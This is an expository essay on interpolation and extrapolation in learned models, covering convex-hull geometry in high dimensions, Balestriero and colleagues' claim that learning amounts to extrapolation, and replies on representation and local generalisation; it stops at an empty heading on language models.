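# Interpolation and extrapolation in the new outputs of advanced AI models

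## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean for a learned system?

Interpolation estimates an unknown value between known points, and extrapolation estimates one beyond them. Someone who reads a thermometer at noon and at two o'clock interpolates the temperature at one and extrapolates the temperature at six. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites definitions from the 1940s by Kolmogorov and Wiener, who used extrapolation to mean forecasting a random process from its past and interpolation to mean filling in the moments between observations. Machine learning later adopted the terms, along with the expectation that a model works well between its examples and gets worse beyond them. That expectation matters more now that people turn to models for medical advice, scientific prediction and new mathematics, often in cases where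 nobody has checked anything similar.

### A model as a function fitted to examples

A learned model is a function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The input is one photograph, stored as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), and the output is one of the ten classes. A deep network computes such a function using a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the known answers on a finite set of examples, called the training set. A language model is also a function, which takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word.

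The finished function has a value everywhere, including for photographs that nobody has taken yet. How much do the examples settle about those values? By themselves, nothing, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting. Take functions whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. Suppose three examples are known: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess the function f₁(x) = x, which has the value 0 at 0. But consider

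f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero at each of the three examples, so f₂ also fits them perfectly, and its value at 0 is 9. Altogether, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the examples, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them take each possible value at 0. In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and at any unseen input each of the k outputs is equally common among them. A learner with no preference among these functions therefore learns nothing about an unseen input from the examples.

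A learner that rejects f₂ as contrived and considers only simple functions, such as straight lines, does well if the truth is f₁ and badly if it is f₂. Ebtekar and colleagues compare the 361 straight lines in the example with another family of 361 functions, all of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which contains f₂ but not f₁. For a learner restricted to this cubic family, the reverse is true. Preferring low powers of x is not a safe rule in general either, since it fails badly on a staircase function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. Past experience does not solve the underlying problem, because the problems on which a rule has worked are themselves a finite set of examples, and the same counting argument applies to the next problem.

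Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. In the best-known version, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits to Wolpert and Schaffer, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorem treats all observations as equally possible at every point, as if the world had no structure to exploit, and rejects this premise as absurd for any real situation. That is a fair objection to concluding from the theorem that learning doesn't work in practice. But a method still has to get its assumptions about structure from somewhere other than the examples, and the *Treatise* itself supplies a preference for simple theories.

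Inductive bias is what leads a learning method to pick one function out of the many that fit the data. It can be a restriction, as when a statistician allows only straight lines, or a ranking that favors some functions without excluding any. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a high-degree polynomial trained with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. Such a polynomial can bend through almost any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, training returns that line because it is the fit with the lowest penalty. In neural networks, some of the bias comes from the training procedure without anyone having specified it. Theorists understand this best in linear regression with at least as many weights as examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that in this case the usual procedure of adjusting the weights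 in small steps provably ends at the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest overall size.

Researchers disagree about whether such a preference deserves confidence. Wilson points to theorems that cap the expected error of a model if it fits its examples well and compresses into a small file. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model with good prediction, and they suspect that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of method. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Wilson's bounds hold for any ranking of the functions fixed in advance but are useful only if the ranking favours a function that fits the examples. Both sides also assume that new cases arise in the same way as the training cases.

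### Inside and outside the hull

By the standard definition, a new case lies "between" the training examples if it is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This definition also works when each case has several measurements. If a training set contains patients aged 25 and 60, then 40 is a weighted average of the two ages, with weight 4/7 on 25 and 3/7 on 60. No such weights give 70. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the points. For ages, it is the range from the youngest patient to the oldest. Interpolation is prediction at a point inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation is prediction at a point outside it.

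In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of mangoes at a market, with colour and softness each measured from 0 to 1. If the training set consists of three mangoes at (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), their hull is a triangle. A fourth mango at (0.7, 0.7) is within the training set's range for both colour and softness, but it lies well outside the triangle because no mango in the training set was both that brown and that soft.

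The same thing happens with data about people, where more is at stake. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that recommends clinical procedures. Patients in its training set are between 25 and 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients among them are all between 30 and 40. If a new patient is Hispanic and 50, her age is within the range of the whole training set, but the model still has to extrapolate. If ethnicity is coded as 1 for Hispanic patients and 0 for all others, a weighted average of training patients can equal 1 only if all the weight is on Hispanic patients. Their average age must be between 30 and 40, so no weighted average matches the new patient on both ethnicity and age.

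A physician could spot the gap with two features, but nobody can once blood values, laboratory tests, height and weight are added, so the check has to be computed. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) describes a search for non-negative weights that sum to one and, when applied to the training points, reproduce the new point exactly. If no such weights exist, the new point is outside the hull of the training data. This search is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even when listing all the faces of the hull would be infeasible.

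The hull is still a crude way to separate interpolation from extrapolation. It contains points that match no real patient, such as one who is half male and half female, so Yousefzadeh and Cao keep only the points that make sense as patients. It also doesn't account for how densely the data are packed. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known points, than deep inside it where examples are sparse, although they expect points outside to be harder in most practical settings. Finally, the definition doesn't distinguish a step further along a direction in which the data vary from a step in a direction in which they don't vary at all. Ordinary usage calls both extrapolation, but Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls the second hyperpolation.

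### Three distinctions that share a vocabulary

Whether a new point lies inside or outside the hull depends on the point and the training set, not on the model. Researchers often use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" for two different things, and much of the argument over whether networks "merely interpolate" depends on which one a speaker means.

One way to classify a new case is by the process that produced it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses two random processes, one that supplies the training examples and another that appears only when the model is in use. Cases from the first are in-distribution and cases from the second are out-of-distribution. If a hospital trains a model on a random half of its patients, the other half are in-distribution, and patients of a hospital abroad probably are not. The region in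 which a process can produce cases is its support. Where the supports of two processes overlap, the same point could have come from either, so its position alone does not show whether it is in-distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls data out-of-distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs from that in training, so a change in the right answers counts even if the inputs look the same as before. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) uses "extrapolation" for prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is not the same as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples.

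Statisticians often also use "interpolation" to mean exact fitting, where a model reproduces every training example with zero error, because an interpolating curve passes through every point. Sterkenburg and colleagues use "benign interpolation" in this sense, for models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Balestriero and colleagues carefully distinguish this sense from their own. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) points out that a training set has a hull whether or not a model fits it.

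A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe, shows that fitting the training data exactly does not by itself determine whether a network will do well on new data. Zhang's group replaced the correct labels in a standard set of images with random ones. Ordinary deep networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but inevitably failed on new images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training images closely, and they did well on new ones. The training images had the same convex hull in both cases because only the labels changed.

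A case can lie outside the hull of the training data and still be in-distribution. If ten numbers are drawn at random from the same continuous range, each is equally likely to be the largest, and each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the tenth has a one-in-five chance of falling outside the span of the first nine. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) considers points drawn at random from the circumference of a circle. The hull of any finite number of them is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so a new point falls outside it unless it coincides with an earlier one, which has probability zero. Every prediction is therefore an extrapolation, even though every new case comes from the training process. Conversely, the centre of the circle lies inside the hull once the sample surrounds it, although the process can never produce it.

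In Garov and Chaudhuri's version, the process can also produce points inside the circle, but only with a small probability ε. However many examples one collects, their hull contains at most a share ε of future cases. Balestriero and colleagues argue that data with more than a hundred dimensions nearly always behave like the points on the circle.

### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks interpolate or extrapolate. Their success is commonly credited to skilful interpolation between training examples, but Balestriero and colleagues call this a misconception and argue that the models in use extrapolate almost all the time. The dispute is partly about definitions, such as whether to draw the hull around the raw pixels or around some internal description of the image. But what values a trained function takes far from its examples is a question of fact, whatever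 we call the prediction.

A separate dispute, about discovery, is over whether new results from AI systems are recombinations, which join parts that were each present in the training material, or contain something that was not there in any form. In The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, a mathematician recalls assuming, when ChatGPT was new, that language models could retrieve what was already in documents but could not do original mathematics, and concedes that this assumption "has not aged well". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture open since 1946. By the end of November, Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, could list an announced proof, worked out by a mathematician at Anthropic with the company's model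 Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Retrieval alone does not easily explain such results. They could still be recombinations, because a new and correct proof can consist of known parts that nobody had put together. Ord, writing in 2024, thought that the AI systems of the time lacked fundamental creativity, and linked this to their limited ability to generalise into new dimensions.

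Users of these systems face a slightly different question from those two disputes. They have a record of outputs whose correctness someone has established independently of the model, and they need to know when that record supports trust in a new output that nobody has checked. The *Treatise* quotes an assumption stated explicitly by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, that a hypothesis that does well on a large enough set of examples will also do well on others. If the new cases come from the same process as the checked ones, statistics makes this precise, since the error rate on a random sample estimates the average error rate on the rest. That average can hide a small group on which the model is always wrong. If the new cases come from elsewhere, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that even perfect behaviour on the training support need not constrain what the model does outside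 it.

Mathematicians, unlike people in most fields, can prove that a pattern holds beyond the cases they have checked. Anyone can add a few pairs of even numbers and find that each sum is even, but, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains, only a proof shows that this must hold for every pair. The physician with the 50-year-old patient has no such proof, only a recommendation and a record of success with other people.

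## Is learning in high dimensions almost always extrapolation?

The 50-year-old Hispanic patient lay outside the hull because the training set lacked cases like hers. Balestriero and colleagues' claim about data with more than a hundred dimensions doesn't depend on such a gap. It covers even ordinary cases and carefully collected training sets. Their argument is mostly geometry, and a reader with a table of the normal distribution can check a good part of it.

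"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" argues against two beliefs. The first, a common one, is that models succeed because they interpolate well. The second, which many theories of deep learning assume, is that interpolation happens across tasks and datasets. If hardly any new case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, interpolation cannot explain why models succeed.

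### Points, curves and flat spaces

Balestriero and colleagues first experimented on synthetic data. They drew N training points at random, drew one more point from the same source, and checked whether it fell inside the hull, repeating this 500,000 times to estimate the probability. Their simplest source was a Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate independently follows the same bell curve. Laura Ruis repeated the experiments in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Reading from the plots, she found that the new point has an even chance of landing inside the hull with about ten training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. The number needed grows by a roughly constant factor with each added dimension.

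Real data have fewer degrees of freedom than the numbers used to record them, which might make interpolation easier. Each photograph in a series showing a slowly turning head has thousands of pixels, but a single coordinate, the angle, locates it in the series. Such data lie on a manifold, a possibly curved surface of few dimensions inside a space of many. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold is the intrinsic dimension. The second source was therefore a curve, with intrinsic dimension one, that wound through spaces of increasing dimension. The number of training points needed still rose exponentially. The third source was a Gaussian confined to a flat four-dimensional space, and placing that space inside larger ones made no difference. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the number of training points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space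 containing all the data, not on the intrinsic dimension.

Part of this conclusion is exact. The dimension of the surrounding space doesn't matter, because a weighted average of points in a plane stays in the plane. The claim about intrinsic dimension is weaker, because it rests on one kind of curve in a handful of dimensions. A different example is a path of d straight segments, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The smallest flat space containing this path has d dimensions, but a new point on it is a weighted average of two training points whenever one lies on either side of it on the same segment. With ten training points per segment, the chance of this is about 80%, so the number of training points needed grows in proportion to d. On a circle, no number of training points is enough. The number needed therefore depends on how the manifold bends as well as on the dimension of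 the smallest flat space containing it.

### Tests on images

For real data, Balestriero and colleagues used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (about a million larger photographs). Each is divided into training and test images. The researchers reduced the images either by cutting out a central patch or by blurring and shrinking the whole picture, then counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as the number of pixel values rose and became negligible well before the images reached full size. The largest reduced images had 147 values, which is 19% of the number in a full MNIST image and less than 1% of the number in an ImageNet one.

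A test image that falls outside the hull of the training images in these small tests is also outside it at full size. If an image is a weighted average of training images, then its central patch is the same weighted average of their central patches, and the same holds when the images are blurred or shrunk. An image inside the full-size hull is therefore inside every reduced hull, though an image inside a reduced hull may be outside the full-size one.

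Interpolation may happen in a network's representation of an image, the numbers the model uses internally to describe it. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues turned each image into 512 numbers with a random linear projection, with an untrained ResNet-18 network, and with the same network after training on ImageNet. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random. With 10 numbers, between 81% and 95% of test images lay inside the hull, depending on the image collection and the method. The range was 12% to 52% with 20 numbers and 0% to 22% with 30. Training did not reliably increase the share of test images inside the hull. With 30 numbers from the trained network, the shares were 14% for MNIST, 0% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNet. Adding dimensions cannot bring an image inside the hull, so the shares for all 512 numbers can be no higher. However, the arguments in several replies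 to the paper depend on which internal space one should examine.

Pictures of high-dimensional data can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Each corner of a cube in d dimensions lies outside the hull of the other corners, so it is an extrapolation from them. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods for visualizing high-dimensional data to draw such corners in two dimensions. Many corners appear surrounded by others in the drawings, because the methods are designed to keep near neighbours close and discard the information about the hull.

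### Why thirty dimensions are already too many

A point lies outside the hull exactly when some hyperplane through it has all the training points strictly on one side. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

Suppose the data are Gaussian, with each coordinate having mean zero and variance one. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging one, so a typical new point lies about √d from the centre. When the wall passes through this point at right angles to the line from the centre, the half-space beyond it contains the smallest share of the distribution of any half-space through the point. A Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so that share is the probability that a single coordinate exceeds √d. It is about 1 in 1,300 for d = 10, 1 in 260,000 for d = 20, and 1 in 46 million for d = 30.

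In a Gaussian distribution, a typical new point is 3.2 units from the centre in ten dimensions, 4.5 in twenty and 5.5 in thirty. Along any one direction, the farthest of 50,000 training points, the number used in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, typically reaches about 4.2 units. On average, 39 training points lie farther out than the new point in its direction in ten dimensions, but only 0.19 do in twenty and 0.001 in thirty. Somewhere around twenty dimensions, new points start to lie farther out than every training point in their own direction.

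New points don't all lie at a distance of exactly √d. Averaging over the spread of distances gives the chance that at least one training point lies beyond the wall, and the chance that the new point is inside the hull can be no higher than this.

| Dimensions | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of a new Gaussian point from the centre | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Share of the distribution beyond it | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 46 million |
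| Average number of 50,000 training points beyond it | 39 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| Ceiling on the chance of falling inside the hull | 93% | 41% | 5% |
| Measured by Balestriero and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 83–95% | 12–52% | 0–15% |

This is only an upper bound because another hyperplane through the same point may have no training points beyond it, even if this one does. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) gives a general inequality in the other direction. It bounds the chance that a random hull fails to cover a region, using the smallest probability of any half-space that contains a point in the region. For 50,000 training points in ten dimensions, the inequality guarantees nothing until that half-space contains about 94 of them on average, but at the typical distance it contains only 39.

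The measured shares follow the Gaussian ceilings closely for such a crude model, but real images are not Gaussian. When CIFAR-10 images were randomly projected into thirty dimensions, 15% of the test images were inside the hull, three times the Gaussian ceiling.

The same reasoning explains why more data help so little. The distance to the farthest of N Gaussian points in a given direction grows roughly as √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 50,000 points to a million increases it only from about 4.2 to 4.8. For it to reach √d, where new points lie, N has to be around e^(d/2), which is 3.3 million for thirty dimensions and about 5 × 10²¹ for a hundred.

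None of this changes if some coordinates vary more than others. Stretching or squeezing the space along any direction moves the hull along with the points, so whatever was inside stays inside. A direction with a millionth of the variance of the others therefore counts as a full dimension. This makes the hull test oddly sensitive, since a trace of independent noise in every pixel can be enough to put a new image outside. Balestriero and colleagues attribute the different rates of decline in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% to 99% of the variance, but this explanation is doubtful because, for Gaussian data, that number has no effect on which points are inside the hull.

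### What the cited theorem proves

The paper also states the effect as a theorem. In the current version, the N training points and the new point are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point is inside the hull supposedly tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. Ruis quotes a version for Gaussian data with the same threshold.

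Neither version fits the paper's own experiments. In seven dimensions the formula gives fewer than two points, whereas Ruis reads about 250 off the plot. In ten dimensions it gives three, although enclosing any volume there takes at least eleven. In thirty it gives about 1,100, yet with 50,000 training images the share inside was between 0% and 15%. The theorem is about the limit of large d, so mismatches at small d don't necessarily refute it, but an old fact about circles shows that it is wrong in the limit too.

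The training points lie in a ball of radius one, and the wall at a new point x is the hyperplane through x perpendicular to the line from the centre to x. A training point y lies on or beyond this wall exactly when the angle at x between the centre and y is at least a right angle. By Thales's theorem, the points x that satisfy this condition fill the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to y. Its radius is at most one half, so it takes up at most a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the whole ball. If x is outside all N of these smaller balls, no training point lies beyond its wall, so x is outside the hull. The chance that a new point lands inside the hull is therefore at most N/2ᵈ. If N is 2^(d/2)/d, or even several times that, this chance tends to zero as d grows, whereas under the stated theorem it would tend to one. In thirty dimensions, the chance is at most about one in a million with 1,100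 training points and 1 in 21,000 with 50,000.

Balestriero and colleagues credit the 2^(d/2) theorem to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. The original result appears to concern a different event, namely that all N points are corners of their common hull, with none inside the hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues say that it settled a conjecture by Christian Buchta, and the theorem of Buchta's that they quote alongside it is about this same event. The Thales argument gives the right order of magnitude for it. N points form about N² ordered pairs, and each pair has a chance of at most 2⁻ᵈ of allowing a point to lie inside the hull of the others, so all the points are very probably corners as long as N is well below 2^(d/2).

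A similar confusion arises with birthdays. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but a newcomer has only about a 6% chance of sharing one with any of them. Likewise, when a random sample first grows large enough that one of its N points falls inside the hull of the others, a new point will most likely still fall outside.

The theorems that apply to a single new point come from work on random polytopes, the hulls of random points. If new points are uniform in a ball, the chance that one falls inside the hull equals the average share of the ball's volume that the hull fills. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, show that this share jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when N passes roughly d^((d+1)/2), which grows faster than any exponential in d. For Gaussian points, they recover Peter Pivovarov's earlier threshold of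 e^(d/2), which matches the value from the comparison of distances.

| Dimensions | Threshold in the 2021 paper, 2^(d/2)/d | Gaussian points, e^(d/2) | Uniform in a ball, d^((d+1)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 150 | 300,000 |
| 30 | 1,100 | 3.3 million | 8 × 10²² |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁰¹ |

These formulas give only the main term of the exponent, so the entries are rough, especially at the top. In seven dimensions, the Gaussian formula yields 33 points, while the simulation needed 250. Still, interpolation clearly takes far more data than the paper's theorem implies, which strengthens the paper's main conclusion.

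The conclusion extends beyond balls and bell curves. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, prove that the hull needs at least exponentially many points to fill a significant share of the volume when the points come from a log-concave distribution on a convex body. Log-concave distributions are a broad family with a single central hump, and they include the uniform ones. For arbitrary distributions, Bárány, Fradelizi and colleagues (2020), in *Random polytopes and the wet part for arbitrary probability distributions*, relate the part that the random hull misses to the points that a half-space of small probability can cut off, which is the same idea as the wall in the Gaussian case.

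Still, no theorem covers "any high-dimensional (>100) dataset", the phrase used in the 2021 paper's abstract. Bonnet and colleagues also consider training points spread much more widely than the new ones. If each coordinate of the training data varies on a scale far larger than √d, while new points stay at a distance of about √d, then 3d ln d training points are enough to surround the new points in the limit. For a hundred dimensions, the formula gives about 1,400. Someone who can choose the training cases, for example by running simulations at extreme settings, may be able to surround the cases that matter.

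A hull can also fill nearly all of a space and still miss the new cases. Bonnet and colleagues recall a theorem of Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid that, for large d, the hull of slightly more than 1.213ᵈ randomly chosen corners of a d-dimensional cube covers almost the whole cube. With d = 100, that is about 240 million corners out of 10³⁰. Yet a new random corner is outside the hull unless it is one of those already drawn. The hull's volume is therefore informative only if new cases are spread throughout the space.

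### How far outside the images lie

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, had already made this point by 2009, according to an appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) by David Krueger and colleagues. The appendix extends its example of points on a circle to all data of high intrinsic dimension, because in many dimensions most of the volume lies near the boundary. In a hundred-dimensional ball, for instance, 63% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius.

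Some months before Balestriero and colleagues, Yousefzadeh had tested complete images in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) and found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull of the training images. They were also outside it in a trained ResNet's internal representations, both in a layer with 4,096 numbers and in the 64 numbers just before the final classification. In *Over-parameterization* (2022), Yousefzadeh cited the 64-dimensional result as evidence that extrapolation sets in well below the hundred dimensions named by Balestriero and colleagues. This is consistent with the Gaussian threshold, which for 64 dimensions is about 8 × 10¹³ images, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

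Yousefzadeh also measured how far the test images were outside the hull, which is more informative than whether they were outside, since even a small difference can put an image there. For each test image, he computed the nearest weighted average of training images. In one example, this was a blend of only 26 photographs. The distances for CIFAR-10 ranged from about 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, which is the distance between the two most dissimilar training images, and averaged 10%. In the units of his calculation, the average distance to the hull was roughly 1,360, much less than the average distance of 4,838 between two training images. The difference between a test image and its nearest blend tended to involve the object in the picture, not just background noise.

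For comparison, he shuffled the pixel values at random and reports that the distances to the hull grew by orders of magnitude. They cannot have grown that much, because the two most distant points in this pixel space are only about 14,100 apart, roughly ten times the average distance for real images. An image made of independent random pixel values would lie about 4,100 from the average training image. That average is in the hull, so the random image would be at most about 4,100 from the hull. Real test images are therefore closer to the hull than random ones, but probably by a factor of three or less.

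These distances led Yousefzadeh to a milder conclusion than the title of the 2021 paper suggests. He calls image classification extrapolation "to a moderate degree", and he separates extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond it. A classifier trained on shoes does the former when it recognises a new shoe. It would have to do the latter to find tumours in liver scans, which nobody expects of it. Both the new shoe and the liver scans are outside the hull, so being outside the hull is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of extrapolation.

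### From geometry to generalisation

The theorems and the pixel measurements show that, with realistic amounts of data, new cases from the same process as the training data will usually lie outside the hull. Since the hull depends only on the data, these results would be the same for an excellent classifier and for one that guesses at random. Balestriero and colleagues draw several conclusions from them about generalisation, a model's ability to do well on cases it has not seen.

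If every test image is outside the hull, then being outside cannot explain why a model gets some of them right and others wrong. Models classify most of these images correctly, so extrapolation in this sense is compatible with high accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues go further and argue from the superhuman performance of current models that extrapolation is not necessarily something to avoid. That is reasonable for new images of the same kind as the training images, but it does not justify relying on a model for the liver scans. How far good test scores apply to cases unlike the tested ones is a separate problem.

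But they go too far when they write that a model's behaviour inside the hull "barely impacts" its generalisation because new cases lie outside it. The same weights determine a network's output both inside and outside the hull. Yousefzadeh describes how the surfaces that separate one class from another form among the training images, reach the edge of the hull and continue beyond it. Test images lie only a moderate distance past that edge, so their classification depends heavily on where the surfaces cross it. He concludes that interpolation and extrapolation work together. Many continuations fit the examples equally well, and training has to select one, as in the earlier arithmetic with f₁ and f₂.

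The 2021 paper reports no accuracy figures, so it does not test whether models do worse outside the hull than inside. Its set-up would have allowed such a test. With ten selected dimensions, between 5% and 19% of the test images were outside the hull, so one could train a classifier on those ten numbers and compare its error rates inside and outside. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports that the extent of extrapolation is negligible in tasks where deep learning reportedly has no advantage over simple models. Perhaps deep networks are better than simple models at extending a pattern beyond the hull. But in tasks with only a few features, most new cases would also fall inside the hull, and a simple model may do well on those tasks just because they are easy.

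## Does the answer change with the way the data are represented?

It does, as an example with two training points on a circle shows. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the training points are at 0° and 90°, and a model has to predict at 45°. If its input is the angle, the model interpolates, because 45 lies between 0 and 90. If its input is the pair of coordinates, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their convex hull is the straight chord between them. The new point, at about (0.71, 0.71), is 0.29 away from the nearest point on the chord, (0.5, 0.5), so the model extrapolates.

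Other ways of describing the same point give different answers. Squaring both coordinates loses no information in this quarter of the circle, and it moves the new point to (0.5, 0.5), exactly on the chord. Even when the points are described by angle, the answer depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 30° to 390°, the training points are at 90° and 360°, and the new point, at 45°, is outside their range. Ord notes a similar problem on a sphere, where a polygon divides the surface into two finite parts and either could count as the inside.

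Stretching the space never changes whether a point counts as interpolation or extrapolation, but a nonlinear transformation can, and each layer of a deep network applies one to its input. Whether a network interpolates can therefore be determined only for a specified representation.

### Eight numbers behind 128 neurons

Balestriero and colleagues still found nearly all test images outside the hull once they represented the images with 30 of a trained network's internal numbers. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that they should have counted the quantities that vary in the data instead of the neurons. He imagines two neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one value of a stimulus and less strongly to values on either side, along a bell curve. Only the stimulus varies, but as it moves from one training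 value to another, the two responses together trace a curve. As in the circle example, the intermediate points lie off the straight line between the curve's ends.

To find out how many dimensions the activity of a real network varies in, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. He used multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The last hidden layer always had 128 neurons. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 activities into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and rebuild them from those numbers. He fed the rebuilt activities into the last step of the original classifier, which he left unchanged, and measured its accuracy on test images. Accuracy should drop only if this bottleneck is too narrow. On artificial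 data whose dimension he knew, accuracy recovered at the expected width.

Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to match the original accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In these coordinates, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images. With sixteen numbers, only about half were, so Bonnasse-Gahot could check whether the network classified those images correctly more often than the ones outside. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict a correct classification. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor, since closer images were more often classified correctly whether they were inside the hull or not. The main exceptions were the perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers.

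### Is the hull test too easy to pass?

As the circle shows, someone who can choose the representation after training can get almost any answer. Bonnasse-Gahot's method limits this freedom because the autoencoder learned only from training images, and the few numbers it used to represent each image had to preserve accuracy on images outside the training set.

But the hull result doesn't depend on learning. By Ruis's reading of the 2021 simulations, in eight dimensions a new point should have an even chance of landing inside the hull of about 500 random points, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have at least 50,000 training images. Almost any eight numbers computed from an image would put nearly every test image inside the hull. In Balestriero and colleagues' tests, ten random ones put most test images inside, even without training. For Gaussian data in sixteen dimensions, at most about 65% of new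 points would fall inside the hull of 50,000 training points, so "about half" is also unremarkable. Bonnasse-Gahot did learn that eight numbers are enough to preserve these networks' accuracy.

In many dimensions, the test has the opposite defect. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) discusses the test for models that predict how atoms behave, where a point outside the hull counts as a warning. The warning is of little use because nearly every new point triggers it.

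The low dimension is also partly due to the task. A classifier that only has to choose one of ten labels can discard everything else about the image by its last hidden layer. Discarding information is harmless only if the information doesn't matter. A network that ignores ethnicity represents the 50-year-old Hispanic patient by her age alone, which is within the range of the training set. The network now interpolates, but nobody has any more evidence about how the procedure works for patients like her. The training set cannot show whether ethnicity affects the outcome at 50.

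The result about distance is more useful, but it has a similar weakness, because Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance inside the network, where training tends to cluster images of the same class. An ambiguous image may end up between clusters, far from the training images, because the network cannot classify it well. In that case, the difficulty of classifying the image causes the distance, rather than the reverse. Bonnasse-Gahot also regards the fall in accuracy with distance as typical of interpolation, but people expect errors to grow with distance in extrapolation too.

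### Interpolation along a manifold

The best-known version of the representation reply comes from François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. Freeborn (2026) reports in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that Chollet holds that the relevant kind of interpolation takes place along the manifold on which natural data lie. For example, two photographs from the series of a turning head show it at 20° and 40°. Averaging their pixels gives a double exposure with two noses, whereas averaging along the manifold gives the head at 30°. Chollet thinks a deep network learns to flatten the manifold so that simple averaging between neighbours works.

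Chollet calls the resulting ability local generalisation. According to Bonnasse-Gahot's summary, performance does not collapse as soon as a case falls outside the hull, and a network can still fail on a case deep inside the hull if no training example is near it. A network does well on cases near its training examples, with distance measured along the manifold.

This is a reasonable account of the turning head, where the coordinate can be measured. It is harder to apply to mathematics. If mathematical problems lie on a manifold, nobody has written down its coordinates, so nobody can check whether a new problem is near the old ones. Calling a correct answer "local" just because the model got it right would make the theory impossible to refute.

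### What about language models?

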